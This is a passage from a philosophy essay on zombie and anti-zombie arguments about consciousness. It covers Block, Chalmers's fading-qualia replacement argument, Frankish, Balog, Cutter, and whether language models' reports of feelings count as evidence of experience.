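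Raleigh also asks how experience can help to explain our beliefs if the same causes operate in a person and her zombie twin. Someone who has a good reason for a belief must also hold the belief because of that reason, just as a juror must convict because of the evidence, even if she also dislikes the defendant. If physical events fully explain why a woman believes that she is in pain, and would have led her twin to the matching state without any pain, her pain is still an excellent reason for her belief. But it is hard to see how she could hold the belief *because of* her pain.

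## A working copy of a person in other material

Zombie Harry shares every particle with his human twin. A philosopher could keep much less of a person than that before stipulating out the experience, and whether the experience returns depends partly on how much she keeps. We can sort copies of a person by what they share with the original:

| Kind of copy | What it shares with the person | Example |
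|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | everything she would say and do | a machine that looks up its answers |
| Functional | her behaviour, and how her inner parts affect one another | a brain made of silicon chips |
| Physical | all of that, and every particle | the zombie of the earlier sections |

A physical copy is also a functional copy, and a functional copy is also a behavioural one. So if a physical copy could lack experience, copies of the other two kinds could too. The reverse doesn't follow, since someone may think that a silicon copy would feel nothing but that a flesh-and-blood copy would have to feel what we feel.

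### The machine with all the answers

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that copies only behaviour. Block was writing about intelligence, not experience. He was arguing against the idea, derived from Alan Turing's test, that anything able to reply sensibly to whatever we say to it is intelligent.

Two people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Block imagines a team of programmers, with a very large grant, who write the machine's side of all of them in advance. They decide to answer as his Aunt Bertha would. They write one sensible reply to each opening remark a judge might make, then one to each remark the judge might make next, and so on to the end of the hour-long conversation. During the test, the machine only has to look up the judge's remarks so far and print the stored reply.

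Nobody could build this machine. If the judge chose from a thousand remarks at each of twenty turns, the machine would need to store 10<sup>60</sup> branches, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Block's argument only requires the machine to be possible in principle. He says it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because one of its programmers would have thought of any clever pun it made. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

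The method also works for behaviour other than typing. Suppose a Martian's eyes send its brain a series of black-and-white dot pictures, like old newspaper photographs. The number of possible series of a given length is finite, so programmers could in principle store a response to every one. Block concludes that a robot could have every behavioural capacity of a human being and no intelligence.

If the judge asks about Aunt Bertha's knee, the machine may print that the knee kept her awake all night. But the machine has no state like Zombie Harry's, which grabs his *attention and makes him *want it to stop. It runs the same kind of search whether the subject is her knee or the weather. McDermott's argument with the asterisks doesn't apply to the machine, because there is no *pain to compare with pain.

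We can easily leave experience out of this machine, but only because we have also left out reasoning, attention and planning. This doesn't help a dualist, who wants to remove experience and keep the other three. The machine is a problem for anyone who defines pain by outward behaviour, since they would have to say that its knee hurts.

### People in place of nerve cells

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defines a system's inner organisation by how many parts it has, how many states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the parts' earlier states and on outside signals. Anything that follows the same pattern as a person has the same organisation, whatever it is made of. The description must be detailed enough to settle everything the system would do, and for a brain, describing single nerve cells is probably enough. The two systems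 must also be in matching states, because a sleeping woman doesn't share her waking twin's experiences.

In the 1970s Block asked what would happen if the population of China took over the work of a brain. Each person receives signals by radio and passes them on according to simple rules, and the whole network controls a body. (The Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov had used a similar idea in a 1961 short story.) A brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> nerve cells, so each of a billion people would have to do the work of about a hundred. When the body bangs its knee, signals spread through the network and the body winces and says that its knee hurts. Most people find it hard to believe that anything is in pain, even though the network is organised in the same way as someone who is.

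McDermott's "f-zombies" are functional copies too. We could meet one at a party and notice nothing, unless we saw that it didn't eat. To find out what it was, we would have to cut it open or put it in a brain scanner. McDermott allows that it may be impossible to build one from anything but the materials people are made of.

He applies his argument to f-zombies as well as to physical copies, because f-zombies match us inside "down to the flows of information within them". They therefore have *pains, *beliefs and everything else he marks with an asterisk. Here too, the argument has the weakness of matching experience with *experience only in what each does.

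### From the network to the zombie

One of the five arguments that Chalmers gave in 1996 for the conceivability of zombies starts from Block's people. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A population could have the same functional organisation as a conscious person's brain.
2. We can coherently suppose that the population as a whole has no experience.
3. So a description of the organisation doesn't guarantee experience a priori.
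4. If we put nerve cells back in place of the people, we add nothing that would guarantee it a priori either.
5. So we can coherently suppose that a being with a person's brain has no experience.

Chalmers needs it only to be an open question whether the population would have experience. The example helps him because we are so used to finding experience in living bodies that we may assume one can't exist without the other. Once radios replace the nerve cells, it is easier to ask what the organisation guarantees by itself.

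Step 4 is fairly secure. Some physicalists think that experience depends on what nerve cells are made of, but few of them claim that we could work this out by reasoning alone. The move from step 2 to step 3 is harder to defend. When we try to picture the population, we picture a few people with radios, and we wouldn't expect to find a pain in a few nerve cells either. Nobody has followed all the signals and then asked whether experience is missing. Someone can know where every piece is on a chessboard and not see that it is checkmate. If experience follows from organisation as checkmate follows from the position of the pieces, the question about the population seems open but isn't, and we have shown only that its lack of experience is conceivable at first sight.

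### Replacing a brain cell by cell

Chalmers also argues that a functional copy would in fact have experience. Suppose that under our laws of nature a copy made of silicon chips could lack it. He calls this copy Robot. Now suppose that while a man watches a basketball game, his nerve cells are replaced one by one, each with a chip that responds to every signal just as the cell did, until only chips are left. His organisation stays the same at every stage, so the replacements don't change what he says or does. He begins with vivid experiences and ends up with none, like Robot.

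This could happen in two ways. First, his experience might vanish all at once when a particular cell was replaced. We could then switch his whole visual experience on and off by swapping that cell for a chip and back. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, because no known fundamental law of nature contains a sudden jump of that kind.

Otherwise the experience fades. Chalmers describes a man halfway through the process, whom he calls Joe. Joe exclaims at bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only a tepid pink. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only the faintest twinge. He is awake and as rational as ever, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers thinks it much more likely that Joe's experience never faded. If so, Robot has experience too, and the assumption was false.

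Some people go blind and sincerely insist that they can see, but Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, unlike Joe's. John Searle suggested that someone in Joe's position might realise he was going blind and want to cry out, but hear his own voice calmly reporting a red object. But Joe's remaining nerve cells are doing exactly what they would have done without the chips, so nothing in his head could correspond to this new thought.

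The same argument leads to Block's population if we replace the cells with tiny people carrying radios. Chalmers accepts that this population would have experience. He says the same of a system in which one clerk does all the work and keeps track of every cell on paper, although the experience would belong to the system, not the clerk. He replies to anyone who finds this absurd that it seems equally absurd for a mass of nerve cells to have experience, "and yet it happens".

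The argument depends on the claim that rational beings are generally right about their own experience. All the evidence for this comes from beings with ordinary brains, and we collect much of it by asking them. Joe would give the same answers whether or not his experience had faded, so we can't learn much about him from this evidence. Chalmers argues that his conclusion is plausible and doesn't claim to have proved it.

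He thinks another version is stronger. A surgeon gives a woman a silicon duplicate of one small part of her brain and a switch that puts either the duplicate or the original in control. If the chips gave rise to different experiences, the apple on her desk might look red, then blue, then red again as she flicked the switch. She could pay full attention and still notice nothing, because her organisation would be the same in both positions.

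In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) argues that this isn't absurd, because introspection could easily miss a real change in experience if exactly the same signals still reached the front of the brain. Similarly, a security guard wouldn't notice if somebody replaced a camera with another that sent the same picture. The objection is good if we learn about our experiences by monitoring them, as the guard monitors the corridor, but less convincing if we are directly acquainted with them, as Chalmers believes.

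### Why Chalmers can hold both views

Chalmers uses Block's people in two arguments. In the first, they help to show that a functional copy without experience is conceivable. In the second, he concludes that they would have experience. The arguments are consistent because the first is about what reasoning can rule out and the second is about what our laws of nature allow. He points out that we can understand the description of a world without relativity, and that this doesn't count against Einstein's theory.

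On Chalmers's view, if we define experience out of a functional copy, natural law brings it back, as it brings pollution back to clean coal. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that Chalmers's principle allows for worlds with other laws, where the material of a functional copy changes its experience or leaves it with none. The principle could also be true if our laws allowed only nerve cells and similar tissue to have the right organisation, in which case there could be no silicon copies for it to apply to.

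Chalmers gives two reasons why the replacement argument doesn't prove that functional zombies are inconceivable. The first is that Joe's situation, though very unlikely, contains no obvious contradiction. The second is that the argument begins with someone who has experience. Even if Joe's situation were contradictory, the argument would show at most that if one system with a certain organisation has experience, every system with that organisation does. We know that one such system has experience because we have it ourselves, and we didn't work that out from a description of our brains. In a zombie world, surgeons could replace a man's nerve cells one at a time and no experience would fade, because he would have had none to begin with.

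So the replacement argument supports McDermott's view that experience returns when we copy a person's organisation, but it doesn't establish all he wants, because a dualist can accept every step and still believe that zombies are possible.

### Silicon beings with something of their own

In a passage that McDermott quotes, Papineau imagines functional copies of us built from silicon chips. He says they would form concepts that work like our phenomenal concepts. A silicon Mary would have to leave her black-and-white room to acquire the silicon version of our concept of seeing red. Her concept would refer to a state of her chips, and Papineau calls such states "schmonscious". If we tell silicon philosophers that they lack consciousness, they can answer that we lack schmonsciousness, since we aren't made of silicon.

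Harry couldn't give this answer, because he has no state that his human twin lacks. A silicon being does have something that we don't. In terms of the football example, Anna has left the field, and a different player with a name of her own is now in goal.

McDermott imagines the two communities living side by side and trading, each wondering whether the other's version of consciousness is real. He adds that there could be four such groups, each trading with only two of the others. Every group would be certain that its own consciousness was real, on the same sort of evidence. He compares them to seventeenth-century Europeans at war over who had the right theory of God.

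Block considers a similar complaint about his machine: perhaps it lacks intelligence, but we lack its "shmintelligence", and we have no grounds for calling ours better. He replies that he faults the machine for lacking the richness that intelligence requires, not merely for being different. Perhaps it lacks this richness because it applies no general principles of learning or problem solving. His reply doesn't apply to the silicon beings, whose inner organisation is exactly as rich as ours.

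A physicalist could therefore say that whether silicon beings have experience is partly a question about what our words mean. We learned the word "pain" from cases in which nerve cells had both a certain make-up and a certain role, so we never had to decide which of the two it refers to. If it refers to the role, silicon beings feel pain, and if it refers to the make-up, they have something else that they dislike just as much. This is similar to asking whether a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different structure is a kind of water.

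This is harder to accept about pain than about water. If a silicon being is screaming, we want to know whether it is in pain, and it seems odd that the answer could depend on how we use a word. A dualist will say there must be a further fact. Papineau can reply that there only seems to be such a fact, for the same reason physicalism seems false.

He could also answer Chalmers about Joe. If Joe's concepts refer to whatever states now play the role of his old experiences, then "bright red" may come to refer to a partly schmonscious state as chips replace his neurons. Joe would then be right about his state. But this answer works only if a word's reference can change without the speaker noticing, and Chalmers would say that Joe's concept of what red is like can't change in that way.

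### Machines that learned to talk from us

Recent writers have asked whether language models have experience. A language model is a program that learns from an enormous amount of human writing which words are likely to come next. Developers then train it further to hold conversations. It can describe a sunset or say that it feels lonely.

People were ready to confide in machines long before this. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist. If someone typed a sentence containing the word "father", the program might ask what else came to mind about their father. According to Block, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private.

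A language model is much more capable than that and, unlike Block's machine, it produces sentences that nobody wrote in advance. Block says that if engineers built a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own and not our parents'. So we can't dismiss a language model by comparing it to a toaster.

But it isn't a functional copy of a person. It reproduces a large part of how people write but much less of what they do with their bodies, and its developers didn't copy the pattern of connections in anyone's brain. Its internal processing goes beyond that of Block's robot, but it matches less of a person's behaviour, since Block's robot would act like a person in every situation.

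Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* quotes a 2025 white paper in which Susan Schneider, David Sahner, Mark Bailey and Eric Schwitzgebel warn that a model's reports about consciousness may result from its training on human data. *AI and Consciousness* (2026), a draft of a short book, has a chapter on "the mimicry argument" against consciousness in AI. A hoverfly, for example, has no sting, but it has the yellow and black stripes of a wasp because birds that avoid wasps then leave it alone. Its stripes are therefore worse evidence of a sting than a wasp's are. Similarly, a model trained to write as people write would probably mention pain whether or not it felt any. If its developers have trained it to deny that it has feelings, the denial is no better as evidence.

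In the comments on the Daily Nous post, Patrick Lin argues that we have trillions of examples of consciousness arising from biochemistry and none of it arising from electricity alone. David Wallace replies that we judge other animals to be conscious by how they behave, so an electrical system that behaved in the same way would give us the same evidence, though he agrees that none does yet. His reply is fair when applied to a silicon copy of a person, whose organisation would lead it to complain of pain even if it had never heard anyone else do so. It is less persuasive about a language model, which, unlike a dog, learned to act as if in pain from records of people doing so.

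People in a zombie world would have invented their own words for pain and colour, for the same physical reasons as we did, so zombies aren't mimics in this sense. McDermott's argument depends on zombies matching us inside as well, so it doesn't apply to a language model that writes that its knee hurts. The model has no knee, and we have no reason to assume that anything in it does what Harry's *pain does. Chalmers's argument doesn't apply either, because it requires a series of small replacements that leave the organisation unchanged, and no such series leads from a brain to a language model.

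So neither argument shows that a language model has experience, but neither gives us reason to think it has none. Under Chalmers's principle, a functional copy of a conscious being would be conscious, but the principle doesn't apply to anything else. An octopus isn't a functional copy of a person, but it may well feel pain. In 2025 the philosopher Jonathan Birch defended what he calls a centrist position. He expects many users to mistake mimicry and role-play for a human-like inner life, but he also thinks AI might come to have a very alien kind of experience, and that our theories are too immature for us to tell whether it has.

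## The opposite stipulation: a being made conscious by its physical parts alone

Someone who describes a zombie keeps a person's workings but stipulates that the experience is absent. She could instead stipulate that it is present, which should be simpler if McDermott is right that "it's easier to stipulate something in than to stipulate something out".

He is often right, for a practical reason. Someone who wants a coal fire to smell of lavender can throw lavender on it, because one source is enough to produce a smell. But to keep the smell of sulphur out of the room, she has to deal with every source of it, including the coal.

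Logically, though, adding a feature by stipulation is no easier than removing one. Stipulating that a whole number is even amounts to stipulating that it isn't odd, and neither stipulation can make nine even. We can't add a feature that a thing's other features rule out, just as we can't remove one that they guarantee.

A philosopher can easily add experience to a physical copy of a person if she may also add a soul to have it. Dualists of Descartes's kind won't object, since they think people are like that. But the disputed being has nothing non-physical, so its physical parts alone must make it conscious. To describe it, she must add experience and also exclude anything non-physical that might supply it.

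### Anti-zombies

In *The anti-zombie argument*, Frankish (2007) calls these beings anti-zombies. They are bare physical duplicates of us: they share all our physical properties and have no non-physical ones. Their universe is also a bare physical duplicate of ours, and they have exactly the same experiences as we do. If their brains merely caused experience by some law of nature, the experience would be something extra, and they would not be anti-zombies. If physicalism is true, we are anti-zombies.

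Frankish uses them in an argument that copies the zombie argument step by step:

1. Anti-zombies are conceivable.
2. If anti-zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible.
3. If they are possible, experience is physical.
4. So experience is physical.

The anti-zombie world has all the physical facts of our world. If those facts are enough for experience there, they are enough wherever they hold, including in ours. This is why we can learn about our own experience from a merely possible being. Someone might suggest that we have two matching sets of experiences, one physical and one not, but Frankish answers that we have no reason at all to believe this.

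In 2010 the philosopher Richard Brown described much the same beings and called them "shombies". He also described "zoombies", which copy all of a person's *non-physical* features and have no experience. A dualist will say that experience is one of those features, so anyone who describes a zoombie has kept the experience they meant to remove. McDermott makes the same objection to the zombie. Brown concluded that physicalists and dualists can each invent creatures that pose a problem for the other side's view, and that we can learn only from science which of them are really conceivable.

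### Why zombies and anti-zombies can't both be possible

The two stipulations conflict as follows:

1. Suppose that zombies are possible. Then some possible world has all our physical facts and no experience.
2. So our physical facts don't guarantee experience.
3. Suppose that anti-zombies are possible too. Then in some possible world, the same physical facts are enough for experience without any help.
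4. If some facts are enough for experience without any help, there is experience in every possible world where those facts hold.
5. So our physical facts do guarantee experience, which contradicts line 2.

Frankish adds that only one possible world is a bare physical duplicate of ours. Both sides are talking about that world, and they disagree about whether the people in it feel anything.

If whatever is conceivable is possible, then zombies and anti-zombies can't both be conceivable. Someone who uses the zombie argument therefore has to defend the conceivability of zombies and also find something incoherent in the anti-zombie. Chalmers himself wrote in 1996 that people who call a description impossible carry a burden of proof.

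A defender of the zombie argument can't show that anti-zombies are inconceivable by arguing that zombies are conceivable, because a physicalist can make the same argument in reverse. A separate proof that physicalism is false wouldn't help her either, since she would then not need zombies. Frankish concludes that the zombie argument is either unsound or redundant.

Descartes would object to both arguments. If experience helps to move our bodies, a world with only our physics would not unfold as ours does. Frankish replies that each side can restate its argument using a world where every physical event has a physical cause. The dualist would still have to answer the anti-zombie argument about that world.

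Frankish doesn't expect anti-zombies to convert anyone to physicalism. He thinks the natural lesson is that both arguments fail at step 2. McDermott could instead keep step 2, accept anti-zombies and reject zombies, but he would need a reason for rejecting zombies that doesn't depend on anti-zombies. Frankish suggests arguing that experience consists in what certain states do, but McDermott was already relying on that idea when he listed everything that *pain does. So anti-zombies give him no new evidence for his view of pain, though they show how much would follow if it were true.

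### A mirror for every argument?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Campbell, Copeland and Deng argued in 2017 that every conceivability argument has a "mirror argument", and that nobody can reject the mirror argument without undermining the original. They called all conceivability arguments "logically bankrupt".

Suppose someone argues that a claim could have been false because we can conceive of its being false. One way to mirror this argument is to say that we can also conceive of the claim's being *necessarily* true. If that is possible, the claim is in fact necessarily true, because on the usual view what is necessary is the same in every possible world. Frankish takes an example from Stephen Yablo, about a god who exists in every possible world if he exists in any. We seem able to conceive that there is such a god and also that there isn't. Both can't be possible,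 because he would then exist in every world and be missing from at least one.

Chalmers replies that a god of this kind is not ideally conceivable, because we can conceive of there being none. He gives a similar answer to a physicalist who claims to conceive that P necessarily brings experience with it. One may also doubt that we can conceive of facts about all possible worlds in the way we conceive of a single world's contents. Frankish designed the anti-zombie to avoid this doubt. We need only conceive of one world in which, say, each experience is the same event as some event in a brain, and the conclusion about other worlds then follows.

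"Logically bankrupt" seems too strong as a verdict on every such argument. Suppose someone says that winged pigs are possible because we can conceive of them, and a critic replies that he can conceive of their being impossible. Few people would be persuaded by the critic, because we can go on to describe which bones hold the wings and which muscles move them, while he has nothing further to describe. With zombies and anti-zombies, the details don't favour either side. However fully the dualist describes the nerves, the wincing and the complaints, the physicalist will accept it all as a description of an anti-zombie.

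### If the meaning of "pain" depends on our world

Some physicalists think they can explain why both creatures seem conceivable. John Hawthorne, Robert Stalnaker and David Braddon-Mitchell each proposed that what a word like "pain" refers to depends on what our world contains. Majeed, in *A Priori Conditionals and the Conceivability of Zombies*, defends this "conditional analysis", which has two clauses:

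- If our world contains non-physical states of the relevant kind, "pain" refers to them.
- If it contains none, "pain" refers to the states that do the work of pain.

A will can have the same form. Suppose a man leaves his house to his son if the son is still alive, and otherwise to his niece. A lawyer can understand the will perfectly, but she can't say who gets the house until she finds out whether the son is alive.

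On this analysis, zombies are conceivable because we can't rule out by reasoning alone that our world contains the non-physical states. If it does, those states are what we call pain, and a physical copy of us without them feels no pain. But if our world is purely physical, our pains are physical states, and any physical copy of us has them too. So zombies are possible only if dualism is true, although they are conceivable either way. Majeed adds that few concepts seem to work like this, so conceivability could still be a good guide to possibility for other concepts.

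Hawthorne supports the second clause by imagining an oracle that tells us that nothing non-physical exists. We would go on calling toothache painful rather than decide that nobody had ever been in pain. Braddon-Mitchell points out that philosophers who give up dualism react in much the same way.

Chalmers objected in 2005 that this analysis allows for the wrong zombie, and Torin Alter agreed in *On the Conditional Analysis of Phenomenal Concepts* (2007). They say they can conceive that our world contains all the physical facts *and nothing else*, and still no experience. The analysis's second clause makes that a contradiction. Majeed suggests that they have confused two thoughts. We can conceive that a purely physical world without pain is *possible*, because dualism might be true of our world, but we can't conceive that our own world is like that. Alter answers that such confusions normally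 lose their appeal once someone points them out. Nobody who has had the confusion explained to her still thinks she can imagine Venus existing without itself, but the purely physical world without pain seems as conceivable as before.

They also deny that the second clause is a priori, and the oracle example supports them more than Majeed allows. After hearing the oracle, we would still believe in toothache because our teeth would still hurt. We notice that hurting, and it doesn't follow from what "pain" means. Someone who read a description of a purely physical world, without knowing whether it was her own, could understand "pain" and still wonder whether anyone there felt anything.

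*Circularity in the conditional analysis of phenomenal concepts* (2013) sides with Chalmers and Alter and argues that the analysis is badly incomplete as it stands. One difficulty is specifying which non-physical states are "of the relevant kind". An angel's opinions presumably don't count as pain. But if the relevant states are the ones that feel like pain, the analysis uses the notion it was meant to explain.

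If the analysis could overcome these problems, McDermott would be right about some zombies and wrong about others. A description of "a purely physical world like ours, and nothing else" would include pain because of what the word "pain" means. But if we have non-physical pains, a copy that lacks them is a zombie, and thinking about it further won't change that.

### Zombies who argue for dualism

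In *Conceivability, Possibility and the Mind-Body Problem* (1999), Balog has zombies use the argument against physicalism themselves. She targets a version she finds in Chalmers and Frank Jackson. In this version, if physicalism were true, a perfect reasoner could work out every truth from P. But such a reasoner couldn't work out from P that anyone feels pain, and people do feel pain, so physicalism is false.

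If this argument is sound, there is a possible world that copies ours physically and contains nothing else. In that world a zombie Jackson gives Jackson's lectures word for word. His first premise means the same as Jackson's and would be just as true. Balog thinks the zombie is also right when he says that people feel pain, because his word "pain" refers to the brain state that regularly makes him use it. He can't work this truth out from P either, since the word is no better connected to physics in his mind than in Jackson's. So if Jackson's premises are true, the zombie's are too. But the zombie concludes that physicalism is false, when it is true in his world by stipulation. A valid argument can't lead from true premises to a false conclusion, so at least one premise must be false in both worlds, and Balog thinks it is the first.

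A dualist can escape this objection by denying that the zombie's word "pain" refers to a brain state. If the zombie's claims about pain are false, as Chalmers says of his own zombie twin's claims about experience, then the zombie's argument has a false premise, unlike Jackson's. Balog thinks this makes zombies absurdly deluded. When a zombie says that his friend took an aspirin because of a headache, he seems to have given a correct explanation. She answers critics who think that a being without experience can't mean anything by offering partial zombies, which feel everything we feel except pain.

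Balog's best example is a group of yogis who can directly detect one of their own brain states, which they call "flurg". Detecting it doesn't feel like anything, and they don't know how they do it. Balog says they can't work out from P that flurgs occur, so a yogi who trusted Jackson's first premise would infer that a world could be physically exactly like his and contain no flurgs. He would be wrong, because a flurg is a brain state.

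A dualist may doubt that the yogi is really stuck. P includes the fact that a certain brain state makes yogis say "flurg", and perhaps anyone who understands the word could work out the rest from that, as with "water". Balog would deny that "flurg" means "whatever makes me say 'flurg'". But she also admits that yogis wouldn't be tempted by dualism, because they don't feel that they know what a flurg is in itself. People do feel this about pain, and it is the dualist's main reason for treating pain as special. So even if Balog is right about flurgs, the dualist can reply that pains differ from them in this respect.

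### What we picture and what we only label

Peter Kung's account of imagination, also from 2010, gives both sides a reason to distrust what they find easy to imagine. He divides what we imagine into what we picture and what we merely assign. Suppose a woman imagines her brother winning a chess tournament in Oslo. She pictures a man at a board and people clapping. Nothing in the picture makes the man her brother rather than a stranger who looks like him, or makes the city Oslo. She assigns those facts by attaching labels.

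We can attach almost any label to what we picture. The woman could picture the same man and the same applause without the chessboard, and say that he has just found the largest prime number. Kung concludes that labels give us no evidence that what we have imagined is possible, though the pictured part can give us some.

We can picture the absence of some things, such as a cup, because an empty table looks different from a table with a cup on it. But a picture of a wincing man fits a zombie as well as it fits someone in agony, so "and there is no experience" is only a label we add to the picture. To imagine an anti-zombie, we can picture the wincing man and call up a faint pain to go with him, but "his physical parts produce this by themselves" is also only a label.

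Brown makes a related complaint in the blog post *The Problem of Zombie Minds*. He argues that if zombies were ideally conceivable, we could know that they lack consciousness, and since we can't know this, they aren't ideally conceivable. An opponent will say that zombies lack consciousness by stipulation. Brown replies that this is why physicalists accuse the argument of begging the question. A commenter named Tad objected that the argument needs a zombie world to be possible, whether or not anyone could know about the zombies in it. Tad seems right, as Kripke's example of Nixon suggests, but Brown is right that the stipulation is no evidence that the situation makes sense.

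Kung's account doesn't refute the zombie argument, because we can conceive of something without picturing it, as when we understand that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers defines conceivability by what reasoning can rule out, so a dualist can give up the wincing man as evidence and still hold that no reasoning leads from P to pain.

### Can we conceive of matter being enough?

The dualist can also reply to Frankish more directly that anti-zombies stop being conceivable when we think hard about them. Perhaps nobody can derive a contradiction from "this pain is wholly physical", and Frankish cites Locke, who thought that God could have given matter the power to think. But positive conceivability requires us to imagine physical facts being enough for pain. Thinking of a brain and a pain together doesn't do this, and nobody grasps how the one could be enough for the other.

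Frankish answers that a thing can be hard to imagine without being inconceivable. It is much harder to imagine that Ronald Reagan and Freddie Mercury were the same man than that they were two, but reasoning alone rules out neither. He also sketches how a thought about pain might turn out to be about a brain state. The thought might refer to whatever state regularly prompts it, which in an anti-zombie would be a brain state. A dualist can fairly reply that this doesn't explain how a brain state could hurt, only how a thought could refer to one.

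She may add a principle that Papineau calls the transparency thesis. It says that if two concepts both pick out a thing directly, and not through some feature it merely happens to have, then anyone who has both concepts can tell by reflection that they pick out the same thing. The concept of pain seems to be direct, and perhaps the concepts of basic physics are too. Nobody can tell by reflection that the concept of pain and a concept of basic physics pick out the same thing, so according to the thesis they pick out different things. Frankish doubts the thesis, but he points out that if it is true, the dualist has already refuted physicalism and doesn't need the zombie argument.

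### A dualist argument that removes nothing

Brian Cutter is a dualist who is content to do without the zombies. Cutter, in *The Inconceivability Argument*, says that he never found the zombie argument entirely convincing, and offers this one in its place:

1. It is inconceivable that anyone has an experience wholly in virtue of physical facts.
2. If that is inconceivable, it isn't so.
3. If nobody has an experience wholly in virtue of physical facts, physicalism is false.
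4. So physicalism is false.

"In virtue of" here means that some facts make up another fact. When cars slow down behind an accident until nothing moves for miles, there is a traffic jam in virtue of what the cars are doing, and we can easily conceive of this. Cutter contrasts it with a bearded man who says "abra kadabra". We can conceive of his words *causing* a traffic jam, but not of a traffic jam that consists in his saying them. We also cannot conceive of a lump that is bright pink wholly in virtue of being round.

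Cutter thinks that an experience of pink is related to physical facts as the lump's colour is related to its shape. We can describe atoms in some arrangement, then add their motion, then what causes what, and finally all the mathematics that physicists use. He says it doesn't become conceivable at any stage that the experience consists in what we have described. He accepts that this is far from a proof.

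Anyone who relies on the zombie argument has to accept the first premise, for the reason Frankish gave. If it were conceivable that physical facts make up experience, it would be possible, and zombies would then be impossible. But someone who accepts Cutter's argument can stay neutral about zombies, and can even agree that some conceivable things are impossible. Cutter's example is particles arranged in the shape of a chair that don't make up anything. We can conceive of this, although many philosophers think it impossible. His second premise needs only a weaker principle, that if we can conceive of two facts together, and the first does make up the second, then a perfect reasoner could conceive of the first making up the second.

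The phenomenal concept strategy is less useful to physicalists here. They designed it to explain why we can conceive of something impossible, whereas Cutter asks why we *can't* conceive of something they say is actual. They might answer that our thoughts about pain and nerve cells are too different for us to see the connection. Cutter replies that there is presumably also a psychological explanation of why we can't conceive of a surface that is red and green all over, yet we still think no such surface exists.

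Physicalists have two better answers. One comes from the history of vitalism, since Grew was just as sure that atoms couldn't make up a living thing. The other comes from philosophers such as Papineau, who think that pain *is* a process in the brain. Nobody can explain how Cicero makes up Tully, because they were one man. If pain and the process are one thing, we shouldn't expect to see how the process makes up the pain. Cutter could ask whether we can conceive of their being one thing, but the Reagan and Mercury examples give us reason not to trust our first reaction.

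By contrast, the physicalist cannot use McDermott's objection to answer Cutter directly, because Cutter never removes experience. He imagines a person in pain whose brain is working normally, and asks whether the pain consists in what her brain is doing.

Suppose McDermott could prove that experience always comes back when we remove it. If it came back only because what we kept produces it, as burning coal produces carbon dioxide, zombies would be impossible, but Cutter could agree and remain a dualist. To refute him, McDermott would have to show that experience comes back because it is made up of what we kept, as health is.
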